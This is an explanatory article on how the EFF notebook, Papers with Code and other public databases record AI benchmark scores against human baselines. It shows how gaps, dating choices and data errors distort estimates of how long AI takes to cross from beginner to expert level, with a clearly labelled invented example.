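# Public databases that track AI performance against human baselines

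## What data a traversal time needs

Researchers usually measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might score systems by the percentage of photographs in a collection that they label correctly. Every system takes the same test, so a score from 2015 can be compared with one from 2020. Several organisations have gathered these scores into public databases, some of which also include human scores on the same tests. Researchers can compare the AI and human scores to try to work out when AI reached beginner level, when it reached expert level, and how long it took to get from one to the other.

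Four of these databases differ in who entered the scores and over which years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation in the United States, published its AI Progress Measurement notebook in 2017. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, collected results from research papers and other people's lists. The EFF has not updated the page since that year and now labels it as archived. Papers with Code was a website of leaderboards, each ranking systems on one benchmark, which its users could edit. It started in 2018, and Meta closed it in July 2025, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, a site that promotes itself as a successor. The AI Index, a yearly report from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has tracked the field since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).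 The research institute Epoch AI launched the newest of the four, the AI Benchmarking Hub, in November 2024 with results on two benchmarks (Epoch AI, 2024). The hub now combines results from the institute's own tests with scores from outside leaderboards.

Before any of these databases existed, Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, asked how long AI would take to get from normal human ability to Einstein's, and looked to board games for evidence. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating the world champion Garry Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two. She argued that if AI generally crosses the human range slowly in single skills, a general AI would also need some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. She left open whether general AI would progress like board-game AI.

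### Definitions and the formula

The state of the art (SOTA) on a benchmark is the best score reported up to a given date. The SOTA history is the dated series of record scores. A new result enters it only by beating the previous record, so the scores in it never get worse. Eckersley and Nasser's "metric" is roughly a benchmark, and their "measurement" is the score of a particular system at a particular time.

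A human baseline is a measured or estimated score for people on a benchmark. The human range is the span between a stated low level of human performance, such as a beginner's, and a stated high one, such as an expert's. Some activities have a graded scale. Go ratings, for example, run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 9 dan for the strongest professionals, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, uses that scale in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Most benchmarks have no such scale, so a researcher has to choose the two levels.

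The crossing date of a level is the first date on which the SOTA reaches it. The traversal time, T, is the time between the crossing dates of the low and the high level:

T = t(expert) − t(beginner)

Here t(L) is the earliest date on which the SOTA reaches level L. On benchmarks where lower scores are better, such as those that count errors, "reaches" means "falls to or below".

The traversal time T can be calculated exactly only if the recorded series includes both crossings. AI Impacts found only that Go programs first matched human beginners before 1987, so it gives the time from beginner to superhuman play as more than 30 years. If no system has yet reached the expert level, the time since the beginner crossing is likewise only a minimum for T.

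One of the formula's three requirements is that both crossing dates come from the same metric, with unchanged tasks, scoring and conditions. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges converse with chatbots, fails this requirement because its test questions change every year, and Eckersley and Nasser call its metric "not stable" for that reason. StarCraft, a strategy video game from 1998, has a less obvious problem. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) puts the passage from beginner to high professional level at about 21 years, with AI reaching beginner level almost as soon as the game was released. But the game's built-in computer opponent had access to real-time information that a normal player would not have, so a crossing date based on it isn't comparable with one based on a program without that advantage.

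The formula also needs a complete, dated series of records, at least around the two human levels. The best evidence on completeness is *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 3,765 benchmarks from Papers with Code. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results at three or more points in time. From a sample of papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that the site held about a third of all SOTA results. If each record had an independent one-in-three chance of being included, both of the records that determine T would be present in only about one series in nine. The share is probably higher for famous benchmarks, since an earlier analysis that Ott and colleagues cite found that the omitted papers mostly had few citations.

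The last requirement, at least two human levels on the same task, is the one the databases meet least well. The table format of *sota extractor*, the software Papers with Code used to gather results, has fields for the model, the paper, its date, the code and the scores, but none for a human score. Epoch AI's guide to its hub describes model scores and test settings but no human level. The EFF notebook gives a human figure for some tasks, such as 99% for recognising instrumental music. A chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the best model of each year with one human baseline per benchmark, which gives only one of the two crossing dates needed to calculate T.

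A researcher therefore has to find the second level elsewhere or measure it. AI Impacts got its beginner level for the image benchmark ImageNet by asking a few friends to take the test. Others have stopped trying. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* compares programs with people in five areas, including poker and image classification. Its writer moved away from measuring the gap partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

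### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a benchmark's score is the percentage of exam questions answered correctly. Untrained volunteers average 60%, the beginner level, and the median professional scores 85%, the expert level. The series covers January 2015 to December 2019, during which AI systems set seven records.

| Date of record (invented) | Score (invented) |
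|---|---|
| March 2015 | 48% |
| September 2015 | 55% |
| February 2016 | 63% |
| November 2016 | 70% |
| August 2017 | 78% |
| June 2018 | 86% |
| October 2019 | 91% |

The SOTA first reaches 60% in February 2016 and first reaches 85% in June 2018, so T is 28 months.

A single missing record can make the traversal look slower or faster, or have no effect, depending on where the gap falls. Without the record of June 2018, the first score at or above 85% is that of October 2019, and T grows to 44 months. Without the record of February 2016, the beginner crossing moves to November 2016, and T shrinks to 19 months. Removing the record of August 2017 does not change T.

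If a database starts from all seven records but stores only the best score of each year, as the AI Index does, the beginner crossing becomes "2016", the expert crossing becomes "2018", and T becomes two years. From these years alone, the true value could be anywhere from 13 months (December 2016 to January 2018) to 35 months (January 2016 to December 2018). That 22-month range hardly matters for a traversal that took decades, as in chess, but it is about as large as T itself for one that took two or three years. Two crossings in the same calendar year would give a T of zero.

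T also depends on which expert sets the baseline. With the full table, using the best professional's score of 90% moves the crossing to October 2019 and makes T 44 months, the same figure that the missing record produced. Using a less experienced professional's score of 77% makes T 18 months. No system had crossed a champion's score of 95% by December 2019, so for that baseline T is only known to exceed 46 months.

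Benchmarks differ in which humans they use as the baseline. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* sorts human baselines into four tiers: crowd workers, skilled people from other fields, specialists in the subject, and elite performers such as Fields Medal mathematicians. It lists committees of experts separately. In *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems design experiments, at least two specialists attempted each task after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading, and the best attempt on each task counts as the expert baseline. Because the best attempt can come from a different person each time, that baseline can be higher than any single specialist's overall score. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people produced a human baseline, what their expertise was,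 how long they had and how their test differed from the model's. A database that keeps only the final number omits these details, so readers can't tell which expert a crossing date refers to.

### Which date and whose score

One record can have several dates. A team may post a preprint (a paper put online before peer review) and present the same result at a conference months later. Or it may enter a contest whose organisers publish all the scores on one day.

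The databases date results differently. *Sota extractor* has a field for the paper's publication date, to fill in "if available", while *Evaluation Table Models*, a page of the Papers with Code API documentation, lists a field for the evaluation date. Some of the older computer-vision results in the EFF notebook list only a conference and year, such as "ICCV 2013". Epoch AI links every score to the model's release date, as it explained in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025).

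The effect on T is simple to write down. If the database dates each record some time after the result first existed, then

recorded T = true T + lag(expert) − lag(beginner)

A lag that is the same for both crossings does not change the traversal time. In the invented example, suppose that all the dates are preprint dates and that each paper reached a conference six months later. Using conference dates throughout would still give 28 months, but taking the beginner crossing from a preprint and the expert crossing from a conference would give 34. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) mixes dates in this way, using a contest date for the first crossing and a preprint date for the second.

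When someone tests an old model, the evaluation date can be much later than the release date. Dating the score by release suits questions about when the ability existed, but a new score can then move a previously recorded crossing date earlier. For questions about when the ability was first measured, the evaluation date is the better choice, though the score then appears late even though the model already had the ability.

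Scores also depend on who runs the test. Many records in these databases are developers' own figures for their own systems, which can differ widely from the scores of independent evaluators, who ideally test every model under the same settings. Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify them, because those who run benchmarks often do not report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Stanford HAI also notes cases in which models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports.

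Neither a developer's own score nor an independent one is automatically the right one to use. A developer may know better than an outsider how to get good answers out of its model, or may have tuned the model to the test. A model trained on the test questions will also score too high, whoever runs the test.

For a traversal time, it matters most that both crossings are based on the same kind of score and that crossings by a narrow margin are treated as uncertain. Suppose the invented record of 86% was a developer's figure and an independent test gave 83%. The expert crossing would then move from June 2018 to October 2019, adding 16 months to T. Taking three points off the November 2016 score would move neither crossing, because that score is far from both human levels.

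## The EFF notebook: results collected by hand from papers in 2017

The EFF's database is one long web page. It is a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text, program code, and the charts and tables the code produces. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser built it at the EFF with contributions from four other people and support from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making foundation.

In its launch announcement, EFF, a digital-rights group, complained that there was no good single place to look up the state of the art. It wanted to know which kinds of AI it would have to deal with on legal, political and technical-safety questions, and it hoped that journalists and policymakers could use the data to anticipate risks. Eckersley and Nasser answer "We don't know" to the question of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and add that the project is not meant to find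 out.

The EFF wanted a self-sustaining community to take over the notebook, and anyone could propose changes through GitHub, a site for sharing code. The FAQ attributes missing datasets to the small team: "There are a tiny number of us and this is a large task!" The community did not take over, and the notebook grew only from 1,636 measurements in an early copy, whose newest results date from August 2017, to 1,745 in the final version. The EFF says it stopped updating the page in 2017, but a few rows are later. The latest known are from February 2019, for OpenAI's language model GPT-2.

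### Problems, metrics and measurements

The notebook groups measurements under metrics, and metrics under problems. A problem is an important category of task, such as image classification, and it can contain subproblems. Each measurement has a date and a source. The final version has 58 problems and 135 metrics, but 34 of the problems have no metric. Most of those 34 are hard-to-test problems, such as learning an important fact from a single example.

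Eckersley and Nasser recommend wording a metric as "software is able to learn to do X given training data of type Y", so two metrics can use the same questions but differ in the amount of training data. On bAbI, a set of simple reading-comprehension tasks, the QRN system scored 99.7% after training on 10,000 examples per task and 90.1% after training on 1,000. The notebook lists the first metric as solved and the second as unsolved. Any crossing date for bAbI therefore depends on which metric a researcher picks, and a human baseline doesn't help with that choice, because people don't need thousands of examples.

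Problems also carry tags. Some name a field, such as "vision" or "language", and three concern people:

- "agi" marks what most capable humans can do.
- "super" marks what only the very best humans, or human organisations, can do.
- "verysuper" marks what neither humans nor their organisations can do yet.

Eckersley and Nasser call human performance "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with", and they assigned the tags by argument. They did not tag avoiding reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is given) as "agi" because humans resist it only partly, as addiction shows. They classed some of the problems about scientific papers as superintelligent because so few people can understand papers across many fields. In the final count, 27 problems are tagged "agi", two "super" and none "verysuper".

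The labels "agi" and "super" sort tasks by who can do them. Calculating a traversal time requires a low and a high human score on the same task. The labels don't give these, so nobody can use them to date a crossing.

### The target line

Each metric has at most one human level, which is recorded as a "target" and drawn as a line on the metric's chart. When two metrics share a chart, the plotting code treats their targets separately. For the two versions of bAbI, it hides one of the targets, and for two ways of scoring the same reading test, it gives each target its own colour.

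The tables of results have columns for the date, algorithm, score and source, but no row for human performance. A reader who wants the target as a number has to look in the project's data files or its export in JSON, a plain-text format that other programs can read. The export copies every attribute of a metric, including any target stored with it, but reduces the scale to the label on the chart's axis. A program reading the file therefore has to infer from a label such as "Error" or "% correct" whether a high score is good.

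A separate list gives each metric one of three statuses: "SOLVED", "not solved" or a question mark. The question mark seems to mean that the metric has no target score. For instance, one metric is for a single system that solves every other solved problem in the notebook. The code sets it to unsolved with no target score, and the list shows a question mark. The other two statuses mostly follow the scores. Both metrics for the Children's Book Test, in which a program fills in a missing word from a story, changed from "not solved" to "SOLVED" between the early copy and the final version, which added GPT-2's much higher scores.

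On that reading, the statuses show how many human levels are missing. The figures below are tallies of the final list by subject.

| Subject | Metrics | Solved | Not solved | Question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari video games | 57 | 46 | 11 | 0 |
| Image recognition, including pedestrians | 14 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Questions about images | 12 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Speech recognition | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
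| Reading comprehension | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Science and technical tasks | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Translation | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Chess, Go and other abstract games | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Language modelling | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 135 | 66 | 30 | 39 |

39 metrics, or 29%, appear to have no human level or other target. Some of them still have many scores. CIFAR-100, a test of sorting small pictures into 100 categories, has 36 measurements from 2012 to 2017.

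A status of "SOLVED" does not always mean that a system beat a human score. For three of the 66 solved metrics, the code sets the status directly and links to a paper, without recording a score. One is federated learning, a way of training a shared model without collecting users' data in one place. The other two are methods for making a classifier's error rates equal across groups of people. All three are properties of software, so they cannot have a human baseline.

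Targets on the translation metrics are a weaker guide to human level than targets on an exam. The translation metrics use BLEU, an automatic score that compares a program's translation with ones by professionals. Eckersley and Nasser point out that whether a translation is accurate is ultimately a matter of human judgement, and that BLEU is popular because human evaluation is expensive and hard to replicate. Two good translators can word the same sentence differently, so a professional would not score 100 on BLEU either.

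Apart from the three declared cases, at most 93 metrics can have a numerical target, and each has only one, so the notebook alone can't provide a traversal time for any task.

### The human levels in the text

Besides the targets on the charts, the notebook's text mentions human performance in a few places. The most interesting is for predicting English text. Language models are often scored in bits per character, which measures how surprised a model is, on average, by the next character. If the model gave the character that actually came next a probability p, that character costs −log₂ p bits, and the score is the average over the whole text:

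bits per character = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(characterᵢ | the characters before it)

A model that guessed evenly among 26 letters and a space would score log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Lower is better.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the human figure in 1951 by asking people to guess a text one letter at a time and counting their guesses. Eckersley and Nasser report his result as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Shannon could not observe the probabilities in people's heads, so he used the number of guesses to calculate these two figures as lower and upper bounds on the same performance. The gap between them reflects uncertainty about one human score, so the time an AI takes to improve from 1.3 to 0.6 should not be used as a traversal time from beginner to expert.

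The estimate also depends on the text. Eckersley and Nasser cite later work, from 1978 and 1998, that puts human performance at around 1.3 bits for some texts and much higher for others. Their metric for this task is the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress an extract from Wikipedia, which is a different kind of prose from what Shannon's subjects read. The metric changed from "not solved" in the early copy to "SOLVED" in the final version. Whether the change is right depends on which human figure one accepts, since a program at 1.2 bits would beat the upper bound but use twice as many bits as the lower one.

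The notebook's figure of 99% for human recognition of instrumental music, mentioned earlier, is less well supported. The test uses SATIN, a music database in which 11% of tracks are instrumentals and 89% are songs, a mix that Eckersley and Nasser describe as representative of real collections. A program that called every track a song would be right 89% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. The test instead measures precision, the share of tracks labelled as instrumentals that really are instrumentals. The only explanation given for the human figure is that there are known cases of possible confusion, which sounds more like an allowance for hard cases than a test result. The notebook also describes the 99% as "correct instrumentals detection", which could mean either precision or the share of all instrumentals that people find.

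The notebook's text gives no number for the Atari games, only the remark that programs "now play most but not all of these games better than humans". Its status list marks 46 of 57 games as solved. Much of this literature follows a 2015 paper in which the human was a professional games tester with about two hours' practice on each game, according to AI Impacts' *Atari early*. Atari games make up 46 of the notebook's 66 solved metrics, so its count of cases where AI passes humans depends mostly on one kind of human baseline.

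### How results got in, and with what date

Eckersley and Nasser took results from blog posts, review articles, websites that followed one subfield and, where those had gaps, the research papers themselves. They mainly asked contributors for results at or near the best performance on the date of publication, but they allowed others because they also wanted a sense of how the whole field was doing. The tables therefore include many scores that were never records. The table for CIFAR-10, an easier relative of CIFAR-100 with ten categories, has 56 rows, of which only ten set records. The ImageNet table contains only successive records. Readers can still pick out the records in the tables that include other results.

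Researchers often revise preprints after posting them, so the notebook's main rule for dates covers papers with several versions. If the versions report the same result, the notebook uses the first version's date. If a later version improves the result, contributors should enter the first version's date and score, or enter both versions if each is interesting. One paper on the Children's Book Test has two entries for this reason. Its program scored 69.4% on common nouns in June 2016, and an improved version scored 70.7% in December.

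Eckersley and Nasser write, "We didn't check this carefully for our first ~100 measurement data points". If a row pairs an improved score with the date of a paper's first version, the record is dated too early, and if it pairs an old score with the date of a revision, the record is dated too late. They asked contributors to link to the exact version of a paper once they had checked it, so that others could see which rows still needed checking. A hundred rows is only about 6% of the final total, but it matters which ones they are, because a traversal time depends on two rows.

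Older results often have less precise dates. In the early copy, 24 of the 50 rows for MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, are dated 1 July of some year, which is too many for all of them to be real publication dates. The notebook uses a table to turn conference names into dates, and Eckersley and Nasser invite readers to add missing conferences, so 1 July is probably a stand-in used when only the year was known. Such a date can be wrong by up to six months. If both crossings fall on stand-in dates, the traversal time can be wrong by up to a year.

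The notebook also dates each score by the paper that reported it, which is not always the paper that introduced the system. In the Atari tables, for example, a program called "Prior+Duel" combines two methods, one of them called "Prior". The notebook dates the combined program's first score to 8 December 2015 and the first score for "Prior" alone to 6 January 2016, so the combination seems to be older than one of its parts. A one-month gap is small when progress from a weak score to a strong one took several years, but in some games that progress took only about a month.

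The Atari tables also mix test conditions. Programs start a game either after a random number of idle moves, which the notebook labels "noop", or from a position taken from expert human play, labelled "hs". In one paper, the program DQN scored 1,620 points on the game Alien under noop and 634 under hs, and the table lists the two scores together. To get a proper SOTA history, a researcher has to separate the two conditions and compare each with a human score measured under the same condition.

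### What is missing

The notebook merged several older collections, including Rodrigo Benenson's computer vision website *Are We There Yet?*, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Gabriel Synnaeve's list of speech-recognition results and the Swedish Computer Chess Association's ratings. Agreement between the notebook and one of these collections therefore doesn't independently confirm either.

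The merge also left out some results. The program that copied Benenson's results printed a list of those it had not imported, which is still on the page. The list includes 34 scores from Pascal VOC, a contest in finding objects in photographs, and the final version has no metric for that contest. It also includes five scores for working out the pose of people playing sports, which rise from 55.6% in 2009 to 69.2% in 2013. The notebook has a metric for that task, but the early copy has no table of results for it.

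Eckersley and Nasser had a better reason for leaving out pedestrian detection results. They defined five metrics for it, but noted in the code that performance on these tests is a trade-off between missed pedestrians and false alarms, and that they still had to decide how to turn it into a scale. A detector can miss fewer people by raising more false alarms, so comparing two systems requires choosing an acceptable rate for one of the errors. The date when AI passed human performance would also depend on that choice.

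The few rows added after 2017 show how sparse data can distort a traversal time. For common nouns in the Children's Book Test, the notebook's best score was 71.9% from December 2016 until February 2019, when GPT-2 reached 93.3%. Any two human levels between those scores have the same crossing date, so T comes out as zero. The notebook shows only that both crossings happened within those 26 months, but a reader who misses the gap could mistake the zero for a very sudden leap.

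The chess series is longer, with 38 rows from 1984 to 2017, and its Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, make it easy to choose human levels. A rating of 2,000 can stand for a strong club player and 2,700 for an elite grandmaster. In the early copy, the first program to pass 2,000 is the leader of the Swedish list at the end of 1989, and the first to pass 2,700 is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in May 1997. That makes T about seven years and four months. But the Deep Blue row comes from an answer on Quora, not from the Swedish list, which covers chess programs on ordinary computers. Without that row, the second crossing moves to the end of 2001 and T becomes 12 years.

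Both figures can be reasonable, because the first is about the best machine anyone had built and the second is about programs a person could buy. Neither is exact, since the Swedish entries are all dated 31 December, there is none for 1994, and an Elo rating depends on the pool of players in which it was earned. The notebook can't be used to measure how long chess programs took to advance from beginner level, because its chess data begins in 1984 and the beginner-level crossing that Grace used came about four decades before Deep Blue's win.

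Some labels have small errors that can cause a program to misread the data. One problem is tagged "languge", which the notebook counts separately from "language". The early copy listed the Atari game Pitfall! twice under different spellings, but the final version lists it once.

### Reuse in labour economics

Researchers used the notebook for other purposes despite these gaps in human levels. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018), in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, used its scores to estimate how fast AI had improved in different categories of task. They linked the categories to the human abilities listed in O*NET, a United States government database of occupations, to estimate which occupations the advances affected most. Their method doesn't need human levels because it uses only the rate of improvement, though a missing record can still distort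 that rate.

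## Papers with Code: leaderboards edited by the community

The EFF hoped that volunteers would take over its notebook, but they did not. Papers with Code, which Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched in 2018, attracted several thousand contributors, according to *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2021). The site had about 1,500 leaderboards at the end of 2019, according to a Coursera article. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), which summarises a presentation by Stojnic, gives more than 2,500. Ott and colleagues call it the largest collection of AI benchmark results "by a wide margin", so it is an obvious place to look for records below and above a human baseline.

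### How a leaderboard worked

Each leaderboard covered one combination of task, dataset and metric. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla et al., 2020) gives the example of image classification on ImageNet by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a system's first guess is right. Top-5 accuracy on the same images had its own leaderboard, so one paper could add rows to several leaderboards. The paper on the image classifier EfficientNet, for instance, reports 84.4% top-1 and 97.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and 94.7% on a set of car photographs.

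The data files group the scores a little differently. In the *sota extractor* format, each dataset has one table with a row for each model and a column for each metric, so a single leaderboard is one column. The site also had an API through which other programs could read and add results. Its documentation lists fields for the model's name, the paper, the evaluation date, the scores and a link to an outside source such as a competition. One flag marks results that used additional data, and another marks metrics on which a lower score is better.

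These fields are enough to calculate the state-of-the-art line from the dated rows. Ott and colleagues draw this line through the record scores and show all other scores as dots.

Because the line keeps only the best score, a score that is too high becomes the record until another system beats it, which can make a crossing date too early. A score that is too low usually drops off the line. If it replaced a true record, or if nobody entered that record, the crossing date can be too late but not too early.

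### Where the rows came from

Volunteers typed in many of the scores, and others came from existing lists. *Sota extractor* has programs for importing six collections, including the EFF notebook, NLP-progress (a hand-made list of results on language tasks) and the official leaderboard of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The EFF notebook had itself copied from older lists, so the same score could be passed along through three collections, and agreement between them is weak evidence that it is correct. The import also had no place for the EFF's human targets.

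The third source was software that read papers. Kardas and colleagues, who included both founders, built AxCell for this purpose. It works on LaTeX files, the source text from which most AI papers are typeset, and takes these steps:

1. It sorts a paper's tables into main results, comparisons between versions of the paper's own method, and irrelevant tables.
2. It labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, a model from another paper, or something else.
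3. For each number, it looks for clues to the task, dataset and metric in the table, the caption and the rest of the text, and chooses the most probable leaderboard.
4. It discards results for other papers' models and results with a low probability, and keeps only the paper's best score for each leaderboard.

Kardas and colleagues tested AxCell against results that people had entered through the site's labelling tool. A record counted as correct only if the task, dataset, metric and score all matched. AxCell found 23% of the records, and 37% of the records it produced were correct. In *Efficient Performance Tracking* (2024), Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues later ran it on 36 papers about language processing. It found 14% of the records in those papers, and 33% of the records it produced were correct.

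AxCell was too unreliable for unsupervised use, so the site used it to help human editors. An editor selected a number in a table, and the software suggested the five most likely leaderboards. In a test on speech-recognition and image-segmentation papers, the right leaderboard was among the five in 72% to 97% of cases, depending on the field and the word list the software used. The test started from tables people had already labelled correctly, so its results somewhat overstate the software's accuracy.

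AxCell could only add results to a fixed list of 3,445 leaderboards. Someone had to create a leaderboard for a new benchmark first, so its earliest results depended on volunteers. Those results matter for measuring a traversal time because they often include the first one to pass the beginner baseline.

### People entered as models

The API documentation lists no row field for a human score. Contributors who wanted to record one had to enter people as if they were a model, and a few did. Papers With Code 2, a volunteer site that displays the archived data, has a page for a model called "Human Performance", with results on six benchmarks from two papers. The site counts it as the state of the art on all six.

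The leaderboard for OCW, a collection of puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect* in which players sort clues into groups, includes a row for human performance. The row lists a score of 1,405 correct groups, dated 19 June 2023 and labelled "uses extra data". The label makes sense for a model trained on more than the benchmark's own examples. It is also true of people, who have learned a great deal before they see the puzzles, but it doesn't help readers interpret their score.

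Six is a minimum, since the page lists only rows with exactly that name and would miss one called "Human" or "Expert". Even many times that number would be few among thousands of leaderboards. AxCell probably added few, because a human baseline in a paper's results table is usually there for comparison, and the software discarded such comparisons.

A human row can ruin the SOTA line. In the invented example earlier, suppose a contributor had entered the median professional's 85% as a row dated January 2015. The line would start at 85% and omit every AI record below that level. It would reach both the beginner level of 60% and the expert level of 85% on the first day, making T zero instead of 28 months. On OCW, a language model sets no record until it beats the human row's 1,405 groups, however much it improves on earlier models. Researchers therefore need to remove human rows from the series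 before calculating records, and use them only as levels.

The shortage of human scores also affected how Ott and colleagues compared benchmarks. They thought the best method would be to set a floor from a trivially simple program and a ceiling from a gold standard such as expert annotators, but found that such data did not exist for the vast majority of benchmarks. They used the first and last recorded results instead:

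r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

In the invented series, which runs from 48% to 91%, the rise from 78% to 86% gives r = 8/43, or about 0.19. Readers can use r to compare how suddenly progress came on different benchmarks, but no fixed value of r marks human performance, and r changes whenever a new record extends the series.

### How complete the records were

Ott and colleagues found results at three or more points in time for 52% of 2,447 computer vision benchmarks and 50% of 1,318 language processing benchmarks. To study how records develop, they required at least five entries over at least a year. Only 654 of the 3,765 benchmarks, or 17%, met that condition on any metric.

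Activity was also uneven. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined, and the top 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many as the rest. A popular benchmark may therefore have a usable series of results even though a typical one does not.

A short series can mean that few people used the benchmark or that nobody entered their results. To tell these apart, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random, ten from each field, and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read a random 365 of the citing papers and found new SOTA results in 14, or 3.84%. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would have SOTA results. Papers with Code had SOTA results from 95 papers, which gives the estimate of one third.

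The estimate is rough because it depends on only 14 papers. A 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 365 runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%, so the coverage could be anywhere from about 20% to 54%. The share of series with both decisive records, given earlier as one in nine, could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

It is also unclear what the 14 papers represent. Ott and colleagues describe checking whether each paper reported a SOTA result that Papers with Code did not cover. If they counted only such omissions, the total should be 291 plus 95, and the coverage would be about a quarter rather than a third. Either way, the sample includes only datasets that already had a page on the site, so it leaves out benchmarks that the site missed altogether.

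Ott and colleagues considered the coverage good enough to describe trends across many benchmarks. Gaps in individual series partly average out in such an analysis, but not in a measurement of a single traversal time.

Şahinuç and colleagues looked for gaps from the other side, by starting with papers and listing every result in them. Their dataset, SciLead, has 27 leaderboards from 43 papers on language processing. They write that a large portion of community leaderboards are incomplete and that some contain incorrect information. They illustrate the claim with one paper from 2018, which reports six results:

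| Task | Dataset | Score in the paper | Entry on Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | English news | 91.64 | no error noted |
| Finding names in text | German news | 79.43 | missing |
| Finding names in text | Spanish news | 86.68 | missing |
| Finding names in text | Dutch news | 87.81 | missing |
| Splitting sentences into phrases | CoNLL-2000 | 95.29 | wrong dataset |
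| Labelling parts of speech | Penn Treebank | 97.58 | no error noted |

One paper can't show how common such errors were, but it shows that the site could list a paper without including all its results. An estimate that counts papers, like Ott and colleagues', could therefore overstate how many individual scores the site had.

### Errors in the rows

The wrong dataset label in the table above is more harmful than a missing row. The site listed the phrase-splitting score under Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated sentences. If that score were better than the true results on that leaderboard, it would become a false record.

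Inconsistent metric names caused a more widespread problem. When Blagec and colleagues turned the site's data into a structured database, the Intelligence Task Ontology and Knowledge Graph (ITO), they found more than 800 different spellings of metric names, with over 60 variants for some metrics. Two spellings of the same metric produce two columns, so a program that reads only one misses the records in the other. Two experts spent several months organising the tasks and metrics by hand. The first version of ITO has 26,495 results from 7,649 papers.

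Contributors also disagreed about whether a higher score was better. Ott and colleagues found 662 metrics with a consistent direction and 87 whose direction varied between benchmarks, which they attribute to problems with data quality. The API may have contributed, because when an outside program uploaded a whole leaderboard, the site treated a metric as "lower is better" unless the program specified otherwise. A careless upload of accuracy scores would have reversed their ranking, and the SOTA line would have followed the worst results. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020), an earlier study by members of the same group, comes with a list of the directions and score ranges of the 50 most common metrics, which helps in finding such mistakes.

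Scores can also be on different scales. Şahinuç and colleagues point out that some papers write 0.916 and others 91.6 for the same accuracy. Anyone who takes the maximum without converting the scores will miss records reported on the 0-to-1 scale.

A score can get the wrong date when a paper retests somebody else's system. *LEGOBench* (2024), a test for programs that build leaderboards, uses Papers with Code data and depends on the site to link each score to the right paper, even when the score comes from a comparison in a later paper. A score linked to the wrong paper gets the wrong date, much as in the EFF notebook when a row mixes two versions of a paper. The API also accepted results with no evaluation date, and a row without any date can't be placed on the line.

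Extra training data makes scores harder to compare, though using it is not a mistake. Some models learn only from a benchmark's own training examples, while others also learn from much larger collections. Both could appear on the same leaderboard, and the flag for extra data was off unless the contributor switched it on, so a model listed without the flag may still have used extra data. Leaving out the flagged rows can move a crossing date later, because extra data often improves scores.

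Separating the two groups makes sense for comparing methods with each other, but less sense for comparing them with people, since nobody learns to recognise objects only from the photographs in a benchmark. A researcher can defend either choice, but should use the same one for both crossings.

With open editing, someone could also add false results to favour a particular organisation. *LEGOBench* raises this risk but does not describe a case of it happening.

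### Purchase and decline

Facebook, now Meta, bought Papers with Code in December 2019 and promised that it would "remain a neutral, open and free resource", as CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) recounts. Older citations still worked after the purchase because the site kept its address and the data kept its open licence, but the content behind a link could change at any time. The site rebuilt its data files every day, according to a copy of their documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. A citation without an access date therefore does not identify one version of a leaderboard.

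The most direct account of what happened afterwards is a comment on the technology forum Hacker News (2026). The commenter, who says he handled the purchase for Facebook and then managed the team, writes that it was "super sad" to see the company abandon the original mission and let the site "rot". He gives no dates, and this is one person's view. If he is right, the site was in decline before it closed, and its data from the last years may be less complete than its data from the period that Ott and colleagues studied. The lack of a new record there from 2024 or 2025 would then be weak evidence that nobody set one.

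### Shutdown and archive

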